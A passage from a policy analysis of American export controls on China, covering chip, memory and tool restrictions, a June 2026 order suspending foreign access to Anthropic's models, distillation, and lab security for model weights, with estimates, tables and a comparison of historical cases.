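How much of this the controls provoked depends on what China was already doing. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion), and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, its plan for catching up in advanced industries. CXMT, YMTC and Cambricon were all founded in 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before Washington put the company on the Entity List. SMIC was making simple 7-nanometre chips for bitcoin miners by mid-2022, before the October 2022 controls.

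The second national fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) and the third in 2024 with 344 billion ($47.5 billion). Their timing suggests that neither was set up in response to the latest American measure. The funds came at regular five-year intervals, and officials were already trying to raise up to 200 billion yuan for the second in early 2018, before the ban on sales to ZTE. But the controls may have enlarged the third fund, which exceeded the second by a larger percentage than the second had exceeded the first.

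Orders changed much more than state money did.

| Control | What happened to orders | What firms chose |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Entity listing, 2019 | Chinese firms began to stockpile foreign parts and machines | YMTC was already replacing American technology |
| Huawei loses TSMC, 2020 | SMIC gained Huawei as a customer for advanced chips | Huawei had no foreign alternative |
| Tool and chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese purchases of foreign machines surged | Factories also bought more Chinese tools |
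| HBM controls, December 2024 | Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in a month | AI chipmakers began testing CXMT's HBM |

Huawei's loss of access to TSMC in 2020 probably provoked the strongest response. Before then, Huawei could have its best chips made in Taiwan and had little reason to help SMIC improve. Afterwards, SMIC had a large customer that couldn't leave. Huawei's rivals Xiaomi and Oppo never lost access to TSMC and still had their phone processors made there in 2025, even though they had seen what happened to Huawei and faced the same government pressure to buy Chinese.

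CXMT's customers fit the same pattern. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon have been testing its memory because the controls leave them few other sources. A chipmaker that could buy from SK Hynix would be unlikely to pay more for memory that is a generation behind. The evidence suggests that private firms, with YMTC as the main exception, change what they buy when they face actual shortages but mostly stockpile when they are only warned.

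### Have the controls speeded China up?

Triolo, whose firm advises chip companies, argued in early 2025 that DeepSeek's success and Huawei's steady improvements had begun to show the limits of the controls. He also lists their drawbacks, which include lost sales for American firms, quarrels with allies and more than 800 pages of rules that few officials understand.

An essay published by the Asia Society, with which Triolo is also affiliated, criticises him by name. It says he wants to lift the controls on memory chips and restrict only the most advanced technology. It argues that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so the controls didn't create that aim, but they did force Chinese firms to use worse products during a crucial period. It puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process at 40% to 50% above TSMC's, with about a third of the yield. If that cost is per wafer,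 a working chip would cost SMIC more than four times as much as it costs TSMC.

The disagreement over memory is the easiest to test. Patel, Kourabi and their co-authors, who favour stricter controls, estimated that with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei could have made over 5 million 910C chips in 2026. It is expected to make 1.5 million, less than a third of that. The HBM controls directly limited production of China's own AI chips, so lifting them would have helped Huawei far more than keeping them has spurred CXMT.

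For the dispute as a whole, the game above gives a condition. A permanent restriction backfires only if

d < s × (0.9^T − 0.9^B)

where d is effective denial, s is the substitute's yearly output as a percentage of what the target would have bought freely, T is the number of years until that output arrives, and B is the number of years it would have taken without the restriction. Triolo's side needs a large s and a long gap between T and B. The Asia Society essay implies that both are small. Neither gives a figure for the gap, which matters most.

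Some of the other figures can be estimated. Suppose that without controls Chinese buyers would take 15% of Nvidia's output, which is the share of large AI clusters' computing power that Epoch AI found in China in early 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so China would buy about 15 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million that year, so s is about 7. In a very optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes about 15 million, and s would be 100 if Nvidia's output had stopped growing in 2028. Counting years from the controls of October 2022, the highest denial at which they would backfire is:

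| Chinese output | If China would never have built it otherwise | If the controls brought it forward three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million in 2028 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 15 million in 2030 | 43% | 12% |

Effective denial is far higher than most of these limits. Under the same 15% assumption, Chinese buyers would have taken about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The estimates of smuggled, rented and legal chips imply that they gained roughly 1.4 million that year, of which Huawei made 0.9 million. That leaves about 0.5 million from foreign suppliers, which puts denial at around 85%. Even if foreign supply was three times as large, denial would still be above half.

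Several unlikely things would have to happen together for the controls to backfire in computing power. If Washington lifted them in 2030, the 43% limit would rise to 76%, and to about 94% if other Chinese chipmakers added output equal to a quarter of Huawei's. Both figures assume that China would never have made AI chips in quantity without the controls, but Huawei was already selling Ascend chips before it lost access to TSMC. If the controls only made the industry develop three years earlier, the limit would be about 26%, even with the other generous assumptions.

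The case that export controls backfired is stronger for chipmaking tools. Chinese factories bought more foreign machines after October 2022 than before, so for about two years the controls denied them almost nothing except the most advanced tools, and may even have increased their access to the rest. Chinese toolmakers' home market grew at the same time, and their share of it more than doubled, to 35% in 2025. When controls deny so little, almost any extra effort they provoke is enough to make them backfire.

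Some of those purchases were orders that factories would otherwise have placed later, which fits the decline in China's share of ASML's sales in 2025. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala also argue that Chinese toolmakers would have gained share anyway, through subsidies and official pressure to buy domestic, and that access to foreign machines helps them. Chinese factories often run a domestic machine beside a foreign one and use the foreign machine's results to adjust the domestic one. If that is right, the surge in imports gave Chinese toolmakers better models to copy as well as more factories to sell to.

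## Access to frontier models and the security of their weights

A company that can't get enough chips to train a leading AI model may still be able to use someone else's. It can pay an American lab for access over the internet, in which case the model stays on the lab's computers and the customer sees only its answers. A spy can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the lab's permission, though they still need chips to run it on.

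When a country bans access to its frontier models, the rival's firms have to replace something they were buying, and local developers gain customers. Better security for model weights makes theft harder without cutting off any legal customer. The argument that restrictions backfire should therefore be much stronger against access bans than against securing weights.

### Eighteen days in June

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign staff but did not apply to its older models. Anthropic briefly switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

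The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping people attack computer systems. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. The company was defending its own product, but the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders check.

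Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order surprised lawyers because the department had not previously treated access to a running model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it the power to treat remote access as one. The order cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but it applied to all foreigners. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

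Gordon (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its models in China even before the order. Some Chinese users had found workarounds, and they lost access too. But most of the legal customers the order cut off were in the United States and friendly countries.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the whole order. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious use. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Meanwhile, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, at the government's request.

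### How allies and rivals responded

France moved fastest. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the country would adopt a model based on the technology of the French start-up Mistral, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French supplier to replace the American software company Palantir. President Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). In India, the order prompted proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026).

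Others tried to regain access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron also led talks among G7 countries on letting trusted partners use the best American models. Gordon found that Japan was considering replacing Anthropic with OpenAI, which would have left it just as dependent on Washington.

Much of the apparent response was already under way and belongs in the baseline programme. The European Commission presented its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the plan aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, without confirmed funding. Lecornu's announcement came four days after the order, which is very little time to choose an intelligence contractor, so the French agency had probably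 been planning the change.

Chinese developers gained publicity, at least. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese lab, rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order, the same day the company released a new version of its model. Z.ai said that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". In the week of the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese. But the order came only at the end of that week, and price explains much of their popularity. A million output tokens (words or parts of words) cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

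The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* repeats the Lawfare argument that such cut-offs send foreign users to Chinese AI. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but the evidence from June is mostly speeches and share prices, which indicate alarm much more clearly than how many customers left.

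### Building because access might end

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that a country can provoke its friends into building substitutes without denying them anything. They compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. China built BeiDou, Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. Together, the three efforts cost tens of billions of dollars.

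The GPS example is good but has two limitations. The United States had degraded the signal for years, so other countries were reacting to what had already happened as well as to what might happen. And a navigation system that arrives ten years late still lets people find their position, whereas a ten-year-old AI model would be nearly useless beside a current one.

In the game above, a country that expected an 18-day cut-off like the June order's every year would expect to lose about 5% of its supply, far below the 30% that would lead it to build its own. It would do so only if it took the order as a warning of a much longer cut-off. The 5% figure probably understates the harm to a country's defences, because an interruption could come during a cyberattack. The model by Clayton and colleagues implies that a binding promise of supply could remove the fear of a longer cut-off, but Washington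 kept the right to reimpose the order.

Whether a country can afford a substitute depends on how good the substitute has to be. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train today. At these rates, training a leading model in two years would cost about $5.8 billion, but matching today's model would cost only about $125 million, even if chips got no cheaper. A country that accepted a two-year lag would therefore pay about 2% of what it would cost to keep up.

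These figures leave out skilled researchers, whom many countries can't hire at any salary. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is credibly on track to build frontier models independently. They recommend that other countries run downloadable models on computers they control, which is cheaper and costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded, though China, which makes the best downloadable models, could stop publishing new versions.

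Most national AI programmes also leave the United States with leverage. CNAS found that about 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that replaces Anthropic's model with its own still depends on an American product if it trains and runs that model on Nvidia's chips. Washington may lose leverage over models while keeping most of its leverage over computing power, at least until Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough to export.

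### The labs' own bans

Anthropic had restricted Chinese customers long before the government acted. Its terms already excluded users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned by firms based in excluded countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Chinese firms could use Anthropic's models to improve their own. The ban also covers customers who reach Anthropic's models through cloud services, according to The Decoder.

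Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. That absence probably helped, since developers with no foreign competitor at home find it easier to win customers. But Beijing also controls which foreign internet services people in China can use, so Chinese developers would probably have had a protected market even if American labs had wanted to sell there. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the labs' bans from the effect of Beijing's controls.

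Some users also get around the bans. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding software against about thirty organisations. An account holder's nationality is hard to check, and a spy has more reason to hide it than a business does. Such bans therefore work best against ordinary Chinese companies, the customers a Chinese developer would like to have.

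The labs' losses are more certain. An Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company would lose some business to competitors. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, argued that Anthropic would also lose the experience of serving one of the world's largest AI markets. That is reasonable, but the experience matters less to a company that already has hundreds of millions of users elsewhere.

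### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also use access to build a competitor through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. This falls somewhere between buying access and copying weights, because the developer pays for the answers like any other customer but uses them to reproduce part of the stronger model's ability.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found evidence of increasingly sophisticated distillation, or training on other models' output, using American models, partly to make up for the shortage of chips (Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026)). Distillation isn't illegal, and developers in other countries do it too. When American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry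 denied it and said the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Washington has mostly left the response to distillation to the labs. The Next Web reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and that Beijing threatened "all necessary measures" in reply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation. Anthropic introduced safeguards that month to make its models' answers harder to use for training.

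These safeguards appear to be slowing Chinese labs. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). The same person said the new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

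This is weak evidence about distillation by itself, because it rests on one anonymous source and one late model, and Moonshot's forecast concerns chips. A company behind schedule also has a reason to blame its American competitors. But limits on distillation and chip controls plausibly reinforce each other. A lab that can't learn from a stronger model's answers needs more computing power to get the same result, and chip controls limit how much it can have.

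Stopping distillation could also push Chinese labs to invent more. A lab that learns mainly from the leader's answers has trouble overtaking it, just as Soviet designers who copied IBM had to wait for IBM's next computer. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released a much smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models about three times its size. If that is true, the company found a way to save computing power during a shortage. It is unclear whether the shortage caused the discovery, since every lab is trying to save computing power.

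### Five levels of security

The weights of a leading model may fit on a few ordinary disks, and anyone who copies them avoids the cost of the whole training run. In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of protection according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
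|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for any easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

A rival government is much harder to stop than a criminal because it can spend far more. China has been planning to spend about $295 billion on data centres, and even the largest operation in the table would cost less than half of one per cent of that. Better security can still delay such a state by making the theft take more skilled people and more time. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

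Export law does little to keep model weights secure. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Such a rule can stop a company from sending its weights to a foreign data centre, but it can't stop someone from stealing them.

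### What the labs have promised

The three leading American developers have each published a policy that ties security to how dangerous their models become. In May 2025 Anthropic, whose policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced protections meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful might set the pace.

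The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company has also said that one developer's precautions are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

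OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required strong security controls, without using RAND's scale, for any model that reached a "High" level of capability in a dangerous field. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more careful than the competitor.

Anthropic's first set of measures binds the company whatever others do, but its stronger measures depend on the rest of the industry. OpenAI's requirements also bound that company until a competitor behaved worse. The companies wrote these promises and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did. Anyone relying on a lab's security three years from now should give more weight to the protections it has already built than to those it plans.

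### Three labs and one thief

Suppose three labs have models of nearly equal quality, and each faces a 40% chance over the next few years that a rival state will steal its weights. If a theft at one lab doesn't change the odds at the others, the chance that all three escape is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The rival therefore has a 78% chance of getting at least one model, which would be almost as useful to it as having all three because the models are nearly equal.

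Now suppose that a lab can cut its own risk to 5% by spending heavily on security.

| Labs that do so | Chance that the rival gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| One | 66% |
| Two | 46% |
| All three | 14% |

The first lab to act pays the full price but lowers the total risk by less than 13 percentage points, while the last lowers it by almost 32. Each lab's spending therefore lowers the risk more when the others have already spent.

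The 78% starting risk assumes that the labs' risks are independent, but the labs may use the same suppliers, so a weakness at one may exist at all three. In the extreme case where the rival either succeeds everywhere or fails everywhere, the starting risk is 40%, and securing one lab or even two leaves it at 40% because the remaining lab is still exposed. Shared weaknesses therefore lower the total risk at the start but make it even less useful for one lab to act alone.

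### Can half-finished security provoke?

A rival that finds one lab well protected may turn to the others. Suppose that when the first lab cuts its risk of theft to 5%, the rival moves its people to the other two labs and raises their risk from 40% to 50% each. The chance of at least one theft is then 76%, only slightly below the original 78%. If the risk at the other two rises above about 52%, the rival is more likely to get a model than before the first lab spent anything. That would be a backfire in the game's sense, even though the rival has built nothing.

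If one of three labs improves its security, the chance that a thief turns to the other two depends on what limits the thief. A spy agency with a fixed number of skilled people can move some of them from the harder target to the others. If the agency was already trying as hard as it could at all three labs, it has no spare effort to redirect.

The rival may also respond by spending more on theft. Suppose all three labs cut their risk of theft to 5%, and the rival then spends enough to double it to 10% at each. The chance of at least one theft rises from 14% to 27%, which is still about a third of the original figure. The rival would be better off than at the start only if its extra spending more than reversed the labs' improvements.

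A trade ban provokes a stronger response than protecting model weights does, because a ban creates customers for the substitute. When Huawei lost access to TSMC, for example, it turned to SMIC. Protecting weights brings Chinese developers no new customers, and the lab pays for the security but loses no revenue.

A government that had counted on stolen weights might pay for more research at home once it could no longer get them. The Soviet experience suggests that successful theft can weaken the incentive to invent, so stopping theft could restore some of that incentive. But Chinese developers already have commercial reasons to match American models and are trying as hard as they can, so losing the chance to steal weights would probably add little to their effort.

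### Securing one lab or all of them

A lab has the strongest case for acting alone when it is well ahead. The example assumed three nearly equal models. If instead one lab's model is much better than the other two, and the rival already has a model about as good as those two, only theft from the leader matters. Securing that lab then cuts the relevant risk from 40% to 5%, whatever the others do. Chinese models are already close to the best that the public can use, so the most valuable targets are probably models that American labs haven't released.

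A lab also has its own reasons to protect its weights. They are its main asset, and investors and bank customers will care whether it can keep a secret. Good security takes years to build, because a company may have to change how its researchers work and which computers they use. A lab that waits for an industry agreement before starting will be late when one arrives. An agreement is also easier to reach once somebody has shown that researchers can still work productively under strict rules.

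However, security can slow a lab down. If precautions make the most careful lab lose its lead, a less careful lab will soon have the best weights, and the total risk may be higher than before. This is the main reason for a common standard. If every leading lab has to meet level 4, for example, none of them falls behind the others by doing so, and thieves have no easy lab to target instead.

CoCom shows how such an arrangement can fail, since Toshiba Machine stopped complying once it learned that French competitors weren't. A clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless could lead to the same failure, even if the lab promises to stay a little more careful than that competitor. Labs also can't easily see how well their competitors protect their weights, so a common standard would need inspectors they all trusted.

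Governments could supply the inspectors, and level 5 probably requires their help anyway. The June 2026 order shows that Washington can get promises from a lab quickly, since Anthropic agreed to three within 18 days, but none of them set a standard for protecting weights. A government could threaten to cut off access to a lab's models to get such a standard, but each cutoff would give foreign customers another reason to leave. Requiring good security before a lab trains its next model would put the pressure on the lab instead of its customers.

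A common standard would also need to apply only to models ahead of the best one with published weights. Several Chinese developers, and some American ones, publish their weights, and there is no sense in guarding a model that is no better than one a rival can download for free. Labs would need to know when an older model was no longer covered.

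## How the cases differ and what that implies for compute controls

Both sides of the argument over compute controls cite history, usually one case at a time. The table compares the cases. A question mark means an entry rests on one rough estimate or on judgement. Building times are counted from the restriction, or from the target's decision to build if the target had already started.

| Case | Announced denial | Effective denial | Years to a usable substitute | Baseline programme | Industrial capacity | Result |
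|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British yarn, northern France, 1806 | All | High | Under 1 per mill? | Weak | Good | Spurred |
| British yarn, southern France, 1806 | All | Low | None built | Weak | Good | Not spurred |
| Bomb designs, Britain, 1946 | All | High | 6 | Strong | High | Spurred? |
| Computers, Soviet Union, from 1949 | Listed goods | Partial? | 5, for an outdated model | Strong | Poor for computers | Unclear |
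| Nuclear equipment, Pakistan, 1970s | Listed goods | Low | About 15 | Strong | Low | Slowed? |
| Reprocessing plants, South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | All, with threats | High | None finished | Moderate? | Growing | Slowed, then stopped |
| Reactor, Iraq, 1981 | All | All | Over 10 | Disputed | Low | Spurred |
| Dual-use goods, China, 2007 | Military uses | About 55% | Unknown | Moderate? | Growing | Spurred |
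| Rare earths, Japan and others, 2010 | Quota cut by 72% | High, briefly | A few to use less, over 15 to refine | Weak | High | Spurred |
| Card payments, Russia, 2014 | A few banks | Slight | 1 | Weak? | Enough | Backfired? |
| Hydrogen fluoride, South Korea, 2019 | Licences only | 88% of Japanese sales | Under 1 | Moderate | High | Spurred |
| EUV photoresist, South Korea, 2019 | Licences only | None | Over 7 | Weak? | High | Unclear |
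| Western goods, Russia, 2022 | 36% of imports | 27% of banned goods | Over 8 for many parts? | Moderate | Low | Slowed |
| AI chips, China, 2022 | 85% per chip from 2023 | About 85% in 2026? | Over 8? | Strong | High | Slowed |
| Chipmaking tools, China, 2022 | Depends on the factory | Slight until 2024, except EUV | Under 3 for simple tools?, over 10 for lithography? | Strong | Growing | Spurred, backfired? for simple tools |
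| High-bandwidth memory, China, 2024 | Advanced types | High from 2026? | 2, a generation behind | Strong | Growing | Slowed |
| Enrichment plants, Iran, 2025 | All | High? | Unknown | Strong | Moderate | Unclear |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Two models, all foreigners | All, for 18 days | Unknown | Moderate | Low outside China | Unclear |

### What separates the results

Only two of the 18 rows look like backfires, and neither is certain. Russia had its own system for processing domestic card payments about a year after the first cut-off. Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their share of the home market while Chinese factories kept buying foreign machines. In both cases the target lost little and could build the substitute quickly.

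Weak enforcement alone doesn't predict a backfire. Smugglers, loopholes or other sellers undid much of the denial in six cases: southern France, the Soviet Union, Pakistan, Russia after 2022, and China for both AI chips and tools. Only the tool controls look like a backfire. Leaks ease the shortage, which also weakens the reason to build. Southern France had the worst leaks, and the restrictions didn't spur local production at all because smuggled yarn left local mills without customers.

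A short time to build a substitute is a better predictor. French mills, Russian banks and South Korean chemical firms all had a working substitute within about a year, and all three countries kept it after the restriction ended or changed. Russia's case comes closer to a true backfire because it lost little supply before it had a substitute, while France and South Korea lost a great deal.

Building time is easier to measure afterwards than in advance, so this finding could be circular. Officials can, however, check whether the target's firms already make something similar. France had 900 spinning jennies in 1790, and Korean firms already knew most of what they needed to make pure hydrogen fluoride. General industrial strength says much less. South Korea was equally advanced when it faced Japan's rule on EUV photoresist, and it still buys that from Japanese companies. (The comparison isn't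 perfect, because Japan kept approving photoresist sales.)

Targets had strong baseline programmes in cases with almost every kind of result, so a strong baseline doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. It does limit how much of the target's later progress a restriction can have caused. China's baseline keeps getting stronger. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds that by 2025, patents filed in China were more likely to connect to Chinese science than to any other country's. It concludes that restrictions on scientific exports are losing their effect, and suggests that the United States invest more in its own science instead.

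The size of the announced restriction doesn't explain why the results differed either. Napoleon's decree was the same in both halves of France, but the results differed, while a ban affecting a few Russian banks was enough to prompt Russia to build a national payment system.

These are 18 cases with usable evidence, not a random sample. They exclude threats that worked without being carried out, so the table probably overrepresents stubborn targets.

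### The performance threshold

A threshold limits the performance of each chip, but buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. A threshold without a limit on quantity can therefore deny buyers much less computing power than its announcement suggests. The H800 calculated as fast as the chip it replaced, and the H20 reached China in very large numbers.

John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on competition with China, proposed a different approach in a letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Under his proposal, American firms could sell China only chips marginally better than the best it makes in volume, and China's total computing power could not exceed 10% of America's. In April 2026 he introduced the SCALE Act, which would limit chips to 110% of the performance of the rival's own and require officials to publish the measurements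 (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*). By the figures in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so it would have failed that test.

The limit on the total matters more than the 110%, because it counts chips that China makes itself. Suppose the limit allows China 100 units. If its factories make 20, it can import 80, and if they make 60, it can import 40. New factories don't raise the total until domestic production exceeds 100 units. The rule would remove the extra computing power that China usually gains by making substitutes, but Beijing would still want independence.

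A rule that allowed only enough exports to bring China's chip supply up to a fixed total would be hard to apply, because officials would have to know how many chips China makes. In 2025 the US administration thought Huawei could produce 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If the total were set at 100 units and officials believed China made 20 when it really made 80, they would allow 80 more and China would end up with 160. The extra chips would remain usable for years.

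The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would show whether the rule was failing. AI Frontiers estimated it at between 9 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. If it fell below the chosen level, officials would have misjudged Chinese production, smuggling or both.

### Older chips at a fixed lag

The administration has reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best. A customer who can buy a good foreign chip has less reason to help a domestic maker improve, as Xiaomi and Oppo showed by staying with TSMC.

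A fixed lag, however, follows American progress regardless of what China can make. Feith (2026) told senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If American chips double in power every 18 months, an 18-month lag lets China buy chips four times as powerful as Huawei's when the newest American chips are eight times as powerful. If the gap reaches 17 times, the same lag lets China buy chips 8.5 times as powerful.

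Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, object that H200 sales ease Chinese firms' shortage of computing power for training frontier models. The sales also do little to discourage Chinese chipmaking if Beijing reserves part of the market for domestic suppliers, as it has done. Even friendly countries may resent partial restrictions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that rich countries in the middle tier of an earlier American scheme would resent being kept "a generation behind the frontier".

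How much this matters depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who argue that many decisions about chips depend on whether AI is heading quickly towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or will level off. If the next few years are decisive, the computing power sold now matters more than any Chinese factory that opens in the 2030s. If AI levels off, keeping market share for longer matters more. Selling chips at a fixed lag is therefore a bet on slow progress, which is a poor bet given AI's progress in 2026.

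Orders for Chinese chips are the best measure of whether American chip sales delay China's chip industry. If those orders grow just as fast after American chips arrive, the sales are adding to China's computing power without slowing its chipmakers.

### Tighter controls on tools than on chips

Selling a chip gives the target a fixed amount of computing power, while selling a chipmaking machine helps determine how soon the target can make its own chips, and how many. In the game, if tool controls doubled the time needed to build the substitute and halved its output, the highest level of denial at which a permanent restriction backfires would fall from 23.6% to 7%. Chip controls could then leak much more without backfiring.

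Britain's early policy is the best historical support. It sold yarn and withheld the machines, and French spinners fell behind. The memory controls work similarly, since Huawei could have made more than three times as many AI chips in 2026 with enough foreign memory. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* traces the idea that chips have such weak points to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan wrote at Georgetown University in 2020. A national commission on AI concluded a year later that chipmaking equipment was the best place to apply controls.

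Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, quoted by the Stimson Center, replies that every attempt at exclusion leaves gaps. This is a serious problem for tool controls, because the incomplete ones in place since 2022 are one of the two probable backfires in the table. Tightening them only partway could repeat the mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* draws the opposite lesson from the same facts, taking the progress of Huawei, SMIC and CXMT as evidence that the rules are too loose and the allies too far out of step.

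Under the MATCH Act, if allies made no progress by a deadline, the Commerce Department would intervene using a rule that covers foreign products made with American technology (FDD, 2026). This threat may be the only way to close the gaps quickly, but a surge of Chinese imports before the deadline would be the first sign that it was failing. A more serious sign would be a Chinese-built immersion lithography machine running in an advanced factory at normal production volumes.

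### Enforcement before a longer list

Adding names to a control list raises the announced denial, which alarms the target's government, while enforcing the existing list raises the effective denial, which is what slows the target. In the game, a small ban enforced in full did better than a large one that leaked.

Washington has mostly expanded the Entity List, which grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to roughly 3,300 in March 2025, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. Over the same period, smuggled chips came to supply perhaps 23% of Chinese firms' computing power. If inspectors had stopped half of those chips, they would have removed more than a tenth of that computing power without adding companies to the list.

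Even with current enforcement, though, listing a company does hurt it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares listed firms with others from 2012 to 2024 and estimates that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Most of the effects lasted. The paper's measure of solvency hardly changed, so listing shrank firms without generally bankrupting them. Several studies it reviews found that listed firms also did more research, so a restriction can slow a company and spur it at the same time.

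These losses may overstate the harm to China. Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether a listed firm had moved business to a new affiliate, and Huawei bought its machines through a network of related companies. The list also leads American sellers to avoid customers who aren't on it. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. Chinese suppliers can then sell to customers that Washington never meant to cut off.

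Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that enforcement is unlikely to catch up with a grey market that is growing faster than regulators' capacity. It recommends adding other layers of control, including checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. That is sensible, but it would also require more inspectors. Prices would show whether they were succeeding. If the enforcement budget grew and a banned server still cost little more in China than in America, the extra spending would be having no effect.

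### A stable schedule

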